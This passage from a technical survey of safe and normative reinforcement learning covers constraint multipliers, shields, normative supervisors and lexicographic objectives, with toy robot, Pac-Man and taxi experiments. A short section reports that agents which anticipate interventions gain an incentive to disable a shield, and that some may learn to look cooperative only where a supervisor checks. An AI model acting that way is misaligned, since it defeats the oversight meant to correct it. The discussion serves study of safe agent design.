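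Their argument that no penalty may reach the constrained solution needs adjusting for reinforcement learning. Allowing random policies closes the duality gap, so a right λ exists, but policies that break the limit can tie with the constrained solution at that λ. For an absolute ban, there may be no ties. Even then, the designer has to find a large enough penalty, and their point about accountability still applies, because outsiders can check a limit but not a weight.

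They also exempt penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. For the delivery robot, such an objective would be

E[G] − λ · max(E[c] − 1, 0)

With λ = 10, the road is worth 10, the lawn 14, the courtyard 4 and the one-in-three mixture 14.67. Any fixed λ above 4.67 makes the mixture the unique best policy, which no ordinary penalty can do. But this penalty depends on an average over many days, so it can't be part of the reward for a single day. The algorithm has to estimate the average from a batch of experience.

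Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, used this kind of penalty to train language models so that they would not have to adjust a multiplier. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers to those of earlier methods in about 60% of comparisons. They had also replaced the cost model, so it is unclear how much of this preference was due to the penalty. Like Safe RLHF, their method limits the average cost across answers, not the cost of each answer.

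### Oscillation

The delivery robot's loop ran smoothly because the robot changed its plan as soon as λ crossed 4.67. Suppose it takes ten days to react instead. After λ passes 4.67, the robot keeps using the courtyard for another ten days while λ climbs to 6.8. It then stays on the road until ten days after λ has fallen back below 4.67. The three-day cycle turns into 16 days in the courtyard followed by 32 on the road. The average is still one violation a day, but all 48 violations in a cycle now come in a row.

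Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to the update rule, which only adds up past excesses. They borrowed a remedy from engineering, where thermostats and cruise controls face the same difficulty. If g is the current excess, E[c] − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P · g + K_I · (sum of past g) + K_D · (change in g))

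The proportional term reacts as soon as violations exceed the limit, and the derivative term reacts when they start to rise or fall. This damps the swings, but the designer has to choose three settings. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a set of benchmark tasks, warns that the multiplier oscillates if K_P is too high and becomes oversensitive to noise if K_D is too high.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add a running estimate of the disturbances that push violations up or down, and use it to cancel them before they build up. They also start with a loose limit near the agent's current violations and tighten it gradually. In their benchmark tests, the method cut the rate of violations by up to 74%. The augmented Lagrangian is a simpler option that adds a penalty on the square of the amount by which violations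 exceed the limit. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that it made training steadier and that adding it to a standard algorithm did not lengthen training.

### Violations during training

An agent that starts with λ = 0 has to break the limit before the multiplier rises. In the example above, the delivery robot commits 72 violations in its first 24 days, although its budget allows only 24. The agent in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also broke its limits early in training, while it learned to follow demand for electricity. It complied as its multipliers grew, and by the end it had fewer violations than agents with fixed multipliers.

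This is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real street. Starting with a high λ helps, but *Safety-Gymnasium* notes that it can also keep the agent from learning the task. A designer may still have to search for a suitable range of λ. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents adjust λ after deployment, but only up to a limit set by first testing eight fixed values. The limits ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments.

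### Choosing the budget

A budget is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but its units can be misleading. If the algorithm discounts violations with γ = 0.99, an agent that commits a violation in 10% of its steps, in a task that never ends, has a discounted total of 10. A budget of d = 10 therefore allows violations 10% of the time, which few people would guess from the number. Roy and colleagues avoid this by averaging over steps without discounting, so the designer can state the rate directly. Ubisoft gives the example of a 10% limit on jumping, which lets a character jump when it has to.

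The natural budget for a strict norm is zero, which can be impossible to meet. If the road again carries a 2% risk of clipping a lawn, the multiplier keeps rising until it passes 500 and the robot stays at home. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the designer at least knows to look again.

A budget of 0.02 violations a day lets the robot go back to work. If the designer rounds it up to 0.05 to be safe, the robot has 0.03 to spare, and it uses them to take a deliberate trip through the courtyard about once every hundred days.

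## Shields that block forbidden actions

An agent trained under a constraint can violate it many times before learning to respect it. A shield can prevent violations from the first step of training because it blocks forbidden actions, however much reward they would earn.

A shield for the delivery robot blocks the courtyard plan, so the robot can only stay at home or take the road. It takes the road, for a reward of 10, and would do so even if the reward for crossing the courtyard were a million. The designer has no λ, m or d to tune. This shield is simple because each plan is a single decision. In longer tasks, an action that looks harmless can make a later violation unavoidable, so the shield has to check what each action could lead to.

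### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a rule and a model of the environment. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a version of which also defined the violations for restraining bolts. It must be a safety rule, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Never touch the lawn" is a safety rule, but "deliver the parcel eventually" is not, because it is never too late to comply. The model records only what could happen after each action, without rewards or probabilities. It can be crude, but it must include everything that can really happen.

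One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save energy within these rules.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game. In each turn the environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. To solve the game, the algorithm first discards every position that already breaks a rule. It then discards every position in which every available action could lead to a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more positions to discard. The remaining positions form the winning region, from which the controller can keep the rules forever,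 whatever water levels the environment picks. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

The game for the tank has 602 positions. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 might reach 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away after the valve closes.

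Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the model, such a shield enforces the rule and blocks no more than it has to. If water can flow in faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. But the model only needs to cover what matters for the rule. For a simulated car that had to avoid walls, the shield's only input was which walls were close, and computing the shield took two seconds.

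### Filtering and replacing actions

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A filtering shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A replacing shield lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a permitted one if the proposal is forbidden. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. In one version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked permitted one.

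In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and could surface early only after rescuing a diver. The shield prevented every violation of these rules and left the agent's performance unchanged.

### When every action carries some risk

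A strict shield blocks any action that could cause an accident, however unlikely. If taking the road carries a 2% chance of clipping a lawn, the shield blocks the road and the robot stays at home, as it did under a penalty above 500.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow some risk. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it. The shield permits action a if

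δ × (risk of a) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and δ is 0.5, the agent may take any action with a risk of up to 2%. At least one action always remains available.

This rule doesn't help the delivery robot. Staying at home carries no risk, so any δ above 0 blocks the road, while δ = 0 permits the road but also the lawn and the courtyard. A fixed limit of 5% would permit the road and block the other two. Jansen and colleagues consider a fixed limit, but point out that it could leave the agent with no permitted action in some states.

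The computed risk also assumes that the agent makes the safest choices from then on. An agent that repeatedly takes the riskiest permitted action can end up with a much higher total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses guarantees for probabilistic shields, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its shields on learned models.

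Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. They learned from observation how the ghosts move and computed the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. The table shows averages over the first 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
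| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The scores come from early training, so they show how much a shield helps an agent that is still learning, not how good its final policy is. Computing the shield took about ten minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

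### What the agent learns behind a shield

Suppose the robot's shield substitutes the road whenever the robot proposes the lawn or the courtyard. If the robot proposes the lawn, it drives along the road and earns 10, but the learning algorithm credits the 10 to the lawn. The table compares the resulting Q-values with those under a filter and those under a replacing shield that deducts 1 for every blocked proposal.

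| Plan | Filter | Replacement, full credit | Replacement, 1 deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawn | Never tried | 10 | 9 |
| Courtyard | Never tried | 10 | 9 |

With full credit, three plans tie, which is harmless while the shield is on because all three put the robot on the road. If someone removes the shield and the robot breaks ties at random, it will commit violations on about two days out of three.

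Deducting 1 breaks the tie. An ordinary penalty has to exceed 4.67 to outweigh what the courtyard adds, but the shield already cancels that gain, so any deduction is enough. If the shield is then removed, the robot stays on the road as long as it follows what it has learned. But if it keeps learning with α = 0.1 and tries the courtyard once, the reward of 24 raises its estimate for the courtyard from 9 to 10.5, and it then prefers the courtyard.

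Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training whether or not the agent was punished for proposing blocked actions, because punishment doesn't guarantee a final policy without forbidden actions. Punishment can also slow the search for a good policy. In one of their grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting walls or another moving robot. The only agent that found the best path ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for blocked ones.

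A filter stops the robot from trying the lawn and the courtyard, so its estimates for them keep their starting values. If these are 0 and the road is worth 10, the robot stays on the road even after the filter is removed. But with a running cost of 20 a day, the road is worth −10, so the untried lawn, at 0, looks better once the filter is gone.

### Agents that anticipate the shield

Whether an agent takes interventions into account depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents whose actions may be changed before they take effect. Q-learning ignores the changes if it credits each reward to the action actually carried out and gets to try every action often enough. It learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. (A shield that never lets a forbidden action through breaks the second condition, which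 is why some estimates keep their starting values.)

Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its estimates using the next action taken instead of the one it rates highest. If it uses the action actually carried out, it learns to expect later interventions and prefers situations where they are less likely. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward may even learn to look cooperative wherever a supervisor checks.

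An agent that ignores its shield has no incentive to disable it, but it plans badly. In the earlier alley example, it would enter the alley and turn back with nothing, as it did under policy shaping. An agent that anticipates the shield would take the road from the start, but it would have an incentive to disable the shield.

### Why ordinary shields fit norms poorly

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ask how many norms a designer can express in the temporal logic that shields use. They first prove that no formula can represent "A is obligatory" and be true exactly when the agent complies. Nobody can violate "A is not obligatory", so an agent that does A complies with both statements, but a formula and its negation can't both be true.

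A formula can still describe compliant behaviour, such as "whenever B holds, A holds" for the obligation O(A | B). Exceptions are harder because this logic has no way for one rule to override another, so the designer has to write every exception into the rule's condition. The researchers automated this with an algorithm that uses a theorem prover to check every combination of facts and bans those that involve a violation. Twenty facts have over a million combinations, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

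Another problem is that the formulas describe states, so they can't prohibit actions directly. The researchers had to express "cutting down a tree" as being at a tree now and at cut wood in the next step. Banning that sequence would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies.

Duties that apply only after a violation are lost when norms are translated into a formula for the shield to enforce. Suppose a robot must stay off the lawn, but must drive slowly if it does cross it. A formula that requires full compliance keeps the robot off the lawn, so the duty to drive slowly never applies. A weaker formula allows the robot to cross if it drives slowly, but then the ban has no effect, because crossing slowly satisfies the formula as well as staying away does.

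The researchers worked through both options for a pacifist merchant like the one in the restraining-bolt experiments. The strict formula kept the merchant at home, since it could not reach the market without entering a dangerous area, and the weak one let it walk through both areas, giving up its goods. (They found these paths by hand and did not run a shield.)

Some violations are unavoidable. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel by noon and the road is closed, so even staying at home breaks a norm. No strategy wins the game, and a strict shield has no action it can permit. With a probabilistic shield, every plan has the same 100% risk of some violation, so the shield blocks nothing and the robot is free to choose the courtyard.

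### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), built a filter that can handle these cases. It is the normative supervisor, introduced earlier as a compliance judge, and it checks the agent's options before each action. Its theorem prover works in defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule always holds.
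- A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it.
- A defeater only blocks the conclusion of another rule, which makes it suitable for permissions.

The prover establishes an obligation only if a rule supports it and every rule against it either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one. The designer can therefore add an exception as a separate rule without rewriting the norm. The supervisor removes the actions that the norms forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

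If no action complies with every norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and permits only the actions with the highest score. Suppose the robot with the closed road is subject to five norms: the duty to deliver, the ban on the lawn and three norms about the courtyard. Staying at home and crossing the lawn each violate one norm and score 4 − 1 = 3. Crossing the courtyard violates three and scores 2 − 3 = −1. The supervisor permits the first two actions, and the robot crosses the lawn because that earns more reward. All norms have equal weight, so failing to deliver lowers the score as much as crossing the lawn does.

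The supervisor handles follow-up duties with the same count of violations. In one game Neufeld describes, Pac-Man was caught between frightened ghosts and every move counted as eating one. After Neufeld added the norm that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, moving east or west violated two norms, and the supervisor permitted only standing still. The supervisor also guided the pacifist merchant correctly. The merchant entered the dangerous area it could not avoid, gave up its goods there and stayed out of the other dangerous area.

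The researchers attached the supervisor to a Pac-Man agent that had already learned to hunt ghosts and ran 100 games under each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| No ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |
| No blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| No blue ghosts, avoid risky spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0 | 0.88 |

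The researchers could change the norms without retraining the agent, whereas a penalty would have required retraining. The supervisor also saves a report of every violation it detects. From these reports, the researchers found four spots in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, so they added the norm in the last row. Rare violations may not show up in a hundred games, and Neufeld's later tests did find some, always in situations where every move broke a norm.

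Alcaraz describes a related architecture, Jiminy, that determines what an agent may do by weighing the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

### Planning and training under the supervisor

The supervisor checks only the next action. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route includes a private road it isn't allowed to use. The supervisor makes the car turn round at the entrance, although the car would have taken another route if the rule had been part of its route planning. If the street leading there is one-way, the car has to either enter the private road or drive the wrong way.

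When Neufeld banned Pac-Man from the cells that contain power pellets, the agent won only 13.9% of its games. Its policy kept ranking a blocked direction first and sometimes ranked standing still second, so the agent could stay stuck until a ghost caught it.

The obvious remedy is to switch the supervisor on during training. Neufeld tried this in a smaller maze, where an agent without norms ate 0.851 ghosts per game. The ban on eating ghosts applied to all the agents in the table.

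| Supervisor in training | Supervisor afterwards | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Under 50% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 80.5% | 417 | 0.138 |
| Yes | No | 54.8% | 223 | 0.478 |
| Yes, with power pellet ban | Yes, with power pellet ban | 81.2% | 401 | 0 |
| Yes, with power pellet ban | No | 58.3% | 226 | 0.302 |

Training under the supervisor greatly improved the agent's play, but the agent also started eating ghosts. It had learned to reach a power pellet at the same moment as a ghost. The supervisor could not detect this violation because the ghost was not yet frightened when Pac-Man moved. Banning the power pellet's cell prevented this.

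Agents trained under the supervisor broke the norm much more often when they ran without it. Neufeld attributes this to the forbidden actions they had never tried in training. Those actions still had Q-values of 0, so whenever every permitted action had a negative value, a forbidden one had the highest value.

In the larger maze, the training had almost no lasting effect. Once the supervisor was off, the ghost-hunting agent ate 0.76 blue and 0.77 orange ghosts per game. Pac-Man can't always avoid eating a ghost in that maze, and whenever the supervisor had to allow it, the agent still received the usual reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore used the supervisor's verdicts to punish violations during training.

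## Lexicographic objectives that put norms first

Unlike a shield, which makes an agent comply by removing options, a lexicographic objective leaves every option open and ranks compliance above the task. The name comes from dictionary order, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only to break ties. Similarly, the agent ranks policies by their expected violations and uses task reward only to break ties.

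For the delivery robot, each plan becomes a pair of numbers, with minus the number of violations first and the task reward second. Staying home is (0, 0), the road (0, 10), the lawn (−1, 14) and the courtyard (−3, 24). Home and the road tie for the highest first number, and the road has the higher second number, so the robot takes the road. It would do so however large the task rewards for the shortcuts were, and the designer has no weight to set.

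The lexicographic order can still rank the plans when every plan breaks a norm. Suppose the road is closed and the robot has a duty to deliver by noon. Staying home now scores (−1, 0) because it breaks that duty, so the robot crosses the lawn. A strict shield would block every action in this case.

### Dropping the continuity axiom

The usual justification for maximising the expected value of a single number is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If preferences between lotteries (sets of outcomes with probabilities attached) satisfy four axioms, then each outcome can be given a number such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected number.

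- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

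An absolute priority for norms violates continuity, which would require some probability p of a violation at which taking the road is exactly as good as staying home. Under a penalty λ, taking the road is worth 10 − pλ and staying home is worth 0, so the two are equal when p = 10/λ, or 20% if λ = 50. Under the ranking, no such probability exists, because the road is better at p = 0 and staying home is better at any p above 0.

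Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity can still be represented by expected values. Each outcome may need a list of numbers, which the agent compares in dictionary order, and the theorem does not specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two numbers are enough. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with some chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. If preferences among the safe outcomes satisfy continuity, a safe outcome with ordinary utility u gets the pair (0, u) and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The expected first number is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome.

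This differs slightly from the order applied to the robot above. Safety First treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so the lawn and the courtyard would both get (−1, 0), and a robot that had to choose between them would be indifferent. In the version for sequences of events, nothing after an unsafe event affects the ranking, so it cannot express duties that apply after a violation, such as driving slowly once on the lawn. The axiom is therefore better suited to catastrophes than to violations like trespassing. Ranking by the expected number of violations distinguishes one violation from three.

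### Ranked and constrained policies

For rankings with discounting, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, just as for ordinary rewards. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the robot is likely to start. Suppose the robot may commit 0.1 violations a day on average. If it starts nine days out of ten in a district without lawns and the tenth in a district with a tempting one, it can cross that lawn every time it gets there. If it started every day in the second district, it could cross on only one day in ten and would have to randomise. Under the ranking, it would never cross in either case.

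A constraint with a budget of zero often gives the same policy as a ranking. In another of their examples, an agent walks to a target past an unsafe region. Both the ranking and the zero budget send it around the region, while a penalty that is too low sends it through a corner of the region. But if every policy carries some risk, no policy meets the zero budget, while the ranking still selects the policy with the least risk.

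The proof about deterministic policies requires violations to be discounted, but in a ranked objective, discounting can lead the agent to postpone an unavoidable violation for as long as possible. With γ = 0.9, postponing the violation by one step lowers its discounted count from 1 to 0.9, and this reduction outranks any amount of task reward. Alcaraz recommends leaving violations undiscounted when episodes are finite, because discounting understates distant but inevitable violations.

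### When a finite penalty gives the same choice

No single number can represent the ranking over all possible lotteries, but the robot chooses among only four plans, and any λ above 4.67 makes it take the road, as the ranking does.

Now suppose the road carries a 1% risk of an accidental violation. Its pair becomes (−0.01, 10), which is worse than (0, 0), so the robot with ranked objectives stays home and earns no reward. A robot with a penalty stays home only if 10 − 0.01λ is below 0, which requires λ to exceed 1,000. For any λ between about 4.7 and 1,000, it keeps driving on the road, as most owners would want.

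| Risk of a violation on the road | Choice under the ranking | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Road | 4.67 |
| 1% | Stay home | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | Stay home | 100,000 |
| One in a million | Stay home | 10,000,000 |

With finitely many states and actions, some finite λ always reproduces the ranking's choice. How large λ must be depends on the smallest difference in expected violations between policies, which a designer rarely knows in advance. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

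Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, write the ranking as a sum by allowing an infinite penalty. Let g be 1 if an action is within a chosen distance ε of the best action for the higher goal, and 0 otherwise. The combined value of the action is

Q(x, a) = ln g(x, a) + Q_task(x, a)

Since ln 1 = 0 and ln 0 is treated as minus infinity, an action that fails the higher goal can never be chosen. Their agents choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, so the sum becomes a product, g · e^(Q_task). With ε = 0, the delivery robot's plans get weights of 1 for staying home, about 22,026 for the road, and 0 for the lawn and the courtyard. The ranking can therefore be written either as an infinite penalty added to Q_task or as a multiplier of 0 or 1 on e^(Q_task). Because e^(Q_task)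 is always positive, multiplying it by zero always lowers it, whereas multiplying a negative reward by zero would raise it.

### Learning two Q-functions

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that learn ranked objectives by trial and error. In the simplest, the agent keeps a separate Q-function for each goal. With a norm ranked above a task, Q_V estimates minus the future violations and Q_R the future task reward. The agent chooses an action in three steps:

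1. It finds the highest Q_V among the available actions.
2. It keeps every action whose Q_V is within a tolerance τ of that value.
3. It takes the action with the highest Q_R among those it kept.

Their version of Q-learning also changes the update for Q_R so that it picks the best next action only from those that remain after the second step. Otherwise, Q_R would include rewards from violations that the agent will never commit. This solves the alley problem from the discussion of policy shaping, in which the robot entered an alley to reach a forbidden lawn and then had to turn back. Under the restricted update, entering the alley is worth nothing, so the robot takes the road from the start.

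The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates almost never tie. Suppose the robot learns a Q_V of −0.001 for staying home and −0.002 for the road, although both are really 0. With an exact comparison, the robot would stay home because of an estimation error. With τ = 0.1, both plans remain acceptable and the robot takes the road.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct ranked policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the Q-values of two actions. (This must mean the smallest nonzero gap, since τ cannot be smaller than a gap of zero.) Any τ below 1 is small enough for the delivery robot, but in general the designer cannot know the smallest gap beforehand. For a larger τ, they prove that the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the top goal. This loss can be large because the agent can use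 the tolerance at every step. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows 10 extra discounted violations.

A second family of algorithms trains a policy directly. These algorithms improve the top goal first, then improve the next one while using Lagrange multipliers to keep the first from falling more than τ below the level it has reached. The training loop resembles the one for constraints, except that the algorithm computes the limit during training. The designer can therefore aim for the safest possible policy without knowing in advance how safe it can be.

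The researchers compared both families with constrained methods in three simulated environments. In one, the agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and at every step it had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The agent with two Q-functions was the safest, but it earned no reward. It may have learned what the ranked robot learns when the road carries a 1% risk, or it may have failed to find the goal. The agents that trained their policies directly were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more.

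In the hardest environment, a car had to get through a busy intersection. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the ranked agents still learned to collect more reward for reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. This kind of failure is alarming when the objective is a norm, because an agent that cannot learn to comply pursues its task as if the norm did not exist.

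### Norm-guided reinforcement learning

Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning applies the same idea to norms, using the normative supervisor to check compliance. Whenever the theorem prover derives that the agent's action is forbidden, a second reward function gives −1. The agent learns one Q-function for this reward and another for its task.

The paper proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies count as compliant. Replacing −1 with −50 multiplies every policy's violation value by 50 and leaves their order unchanged. This avoids the problem of choosing a penalty only if the agent keeps the violation value separate from the task value. Neufeld also tested a version that adds the two using a weight, which still has to be large enough.

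The experiment used a 5-by-3 Pac-Man maze with one ghost. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, defined eating a person as not benevolent, and counted eating the blue ghost as eating a person. Agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor filtering their actions.

| Training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
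|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The ranked version and the weighted sum produced identical figures, as expected when the weight is large enough for the problem. Norm-guided training removed five-sixths of the violations. The supervisor prevented almost all the rest, so Pac-Man must usually have had a compliant move available. Incomplete learning therefore probably caused most of the remaining violations. The two methods work well together because the agent learns to plan around the norm during training, and the supervisor prevents violations the agent has not learned to avoid.

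The judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each action, which is a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the robot ought to stay off the lawn, the prover classifies crossing it at any speed as forbidden, so slow and fast crossings both get −1. Neufeld suggests penalties that increase with the number of norms an action violates.

These agents also stored their Q-values in tables. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) combined norm-guided learning with the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues so that it could use neural networks. Its agents complied with the norms and won most of their games in the miniature maze, but they did not reach the same level in a more complex version of the game.

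### Computing the smallest sufficient weights

If a finite penalty can reproduce a ranking, a program can look for the smallest one. Neufeld and colleagues did this for normative restraining bolts, which subtract a separate weight for each norm. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms, and the program works out the weights before training:

1. It computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights.
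2. It picks the policy on the hull that comes first in the ranking.
3. It solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the smallest weights that make this policy better than every other policy on the hull.

With N norms and weights r₁ to r_N, the linear program is

minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every other policy on the hull

Here V* lists the chosen policy's values for each norm and for the task, and V does the same for a rival. The vector w contains the norm weights followed by 1 for the task, and ε is a small positive margin. For the delivery robot there is one norm weight, r, and the hull contains only the road and the courtyard. The condition is 10 ≥ 24 − 3r + ε, which gives an r just above 4.67. With the 1% risk, the ranking puts staying home first. The condition against the road is then 0 ≥ 10 − 0.01r + ε, which gives an r just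 above 1,000.

The researchers tested the method on the travelling merchant with two conflicting norms. The merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas, although every route to the market crosses one. The program computed weights of 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the danger norm. After training, the merchant arrived before sunset. It crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid but stayed out of another that led to more resources.

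The norm with the higher priority has the lower weight because the weights reflect how much extra incentive the merchant needs to follow each norm, not how important the norm is. Reaching the market already earns task reward, so a small penalty for missing the deadline is probably enough.

The merchant also learned a separate Q-function for each norm, so the designer can suspend a norm after training. In another test, a norm banned cutting wood, and a permission to cut some came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and then left the other trees alone. Changing the norms may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the hull.

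Computing the hull is the most demanding step. For the two conflicting norms on a small map, finding the weights took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and less than 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states, so ten norms with two-state automata could multiply it by 1,024. Considering only states that the agent can reach reduces the work. The method also works only with tables of Q-values. In the later Pac-Man study, which used neural networks, the penalties were again found by trial and error.

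### Deliberate slack in the Taxi environments

Alcaraz uses a tolerance for another reason. A designer may find a strict ranking too rigid and want the agent to accept a small risk for a large gain. In δ-lexicographic selection, the agent keeps every action whose Q_V is within δ of the best and then takes the one with the highest Q_R. Alcaraz gives this example:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
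| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict ranking selects a. With δ = 0.3, actions a and c survive the first step, and the agent takes c.

Alcaraz compared strict and δ-lexicographic agents in a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions that depended on conditions such as the time of day and whether a parking place was nearby. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost up to 1 point per step. After two million training steps, both agents complied with the norms and earned 77 points. They fell 2 points short of the best possible compliant score because they could not predict when the time of day would change.

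A second version removed the penalty for waiting before the pickup and added a reward for picking up a passenger. The agents reached the best compliant score, 140.5. Their average reward fell early in training, when they learned to avoid a passenger they could pick up only by stopping illegally, and recovered once they found another passenger at a parking place.

The fourth version, Taxi-D, had a single pavement tile that offered a valuable shortcut. The strict agent did not use it. The other agent, with δ = 1, drove over the tile, which earned it more reward but counted as one violation.

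For the delivery robot, δ = 1 has the same effect. Crossing the lawn commits one violation, which is within the tolerance, so the robot takes that route. No fixed penalty could make it do so. With any δ below 1 it stays on the road, and with δ = 3 it goes through the courtyard.

However, a tolerance of one violation can allow several violations per episode, because the agent applies δ afresh at every decision. Suppose the robot passes three lawns in a row, each offering a shortcut, and computes Q_V as in ordinary Q-learning, assuming the best possible behavior after the current step. Each crossing then looks like one extra violation, so the robot may cross all three. Taxi-D had only one useful shortcut, so the experiment could not reveal this.

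### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety-first order to offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data instead of acting in the environment. Training alternates between an update that reduces the safety cost and one that increases reward. During the reward update, a Lagrange multiplier rises if the cost exceeds a limit. Once the cost is below the limit, nothing in the method favors a safer policy over a more rewarding one. The objective is therefore closer to a constraint than to a strict ranking, although the researchers call the priority strict.

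LexiSafe was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, with five agents trained for each. The table compares it with two earlier methods, LSPC-O and FISOR. Rewards are on a common scale, and the cost limit is 1.

| Method | Reward, first 5 tasks | Cost, first 5 tasks | Reward, other 7 tasks | Cost, other 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
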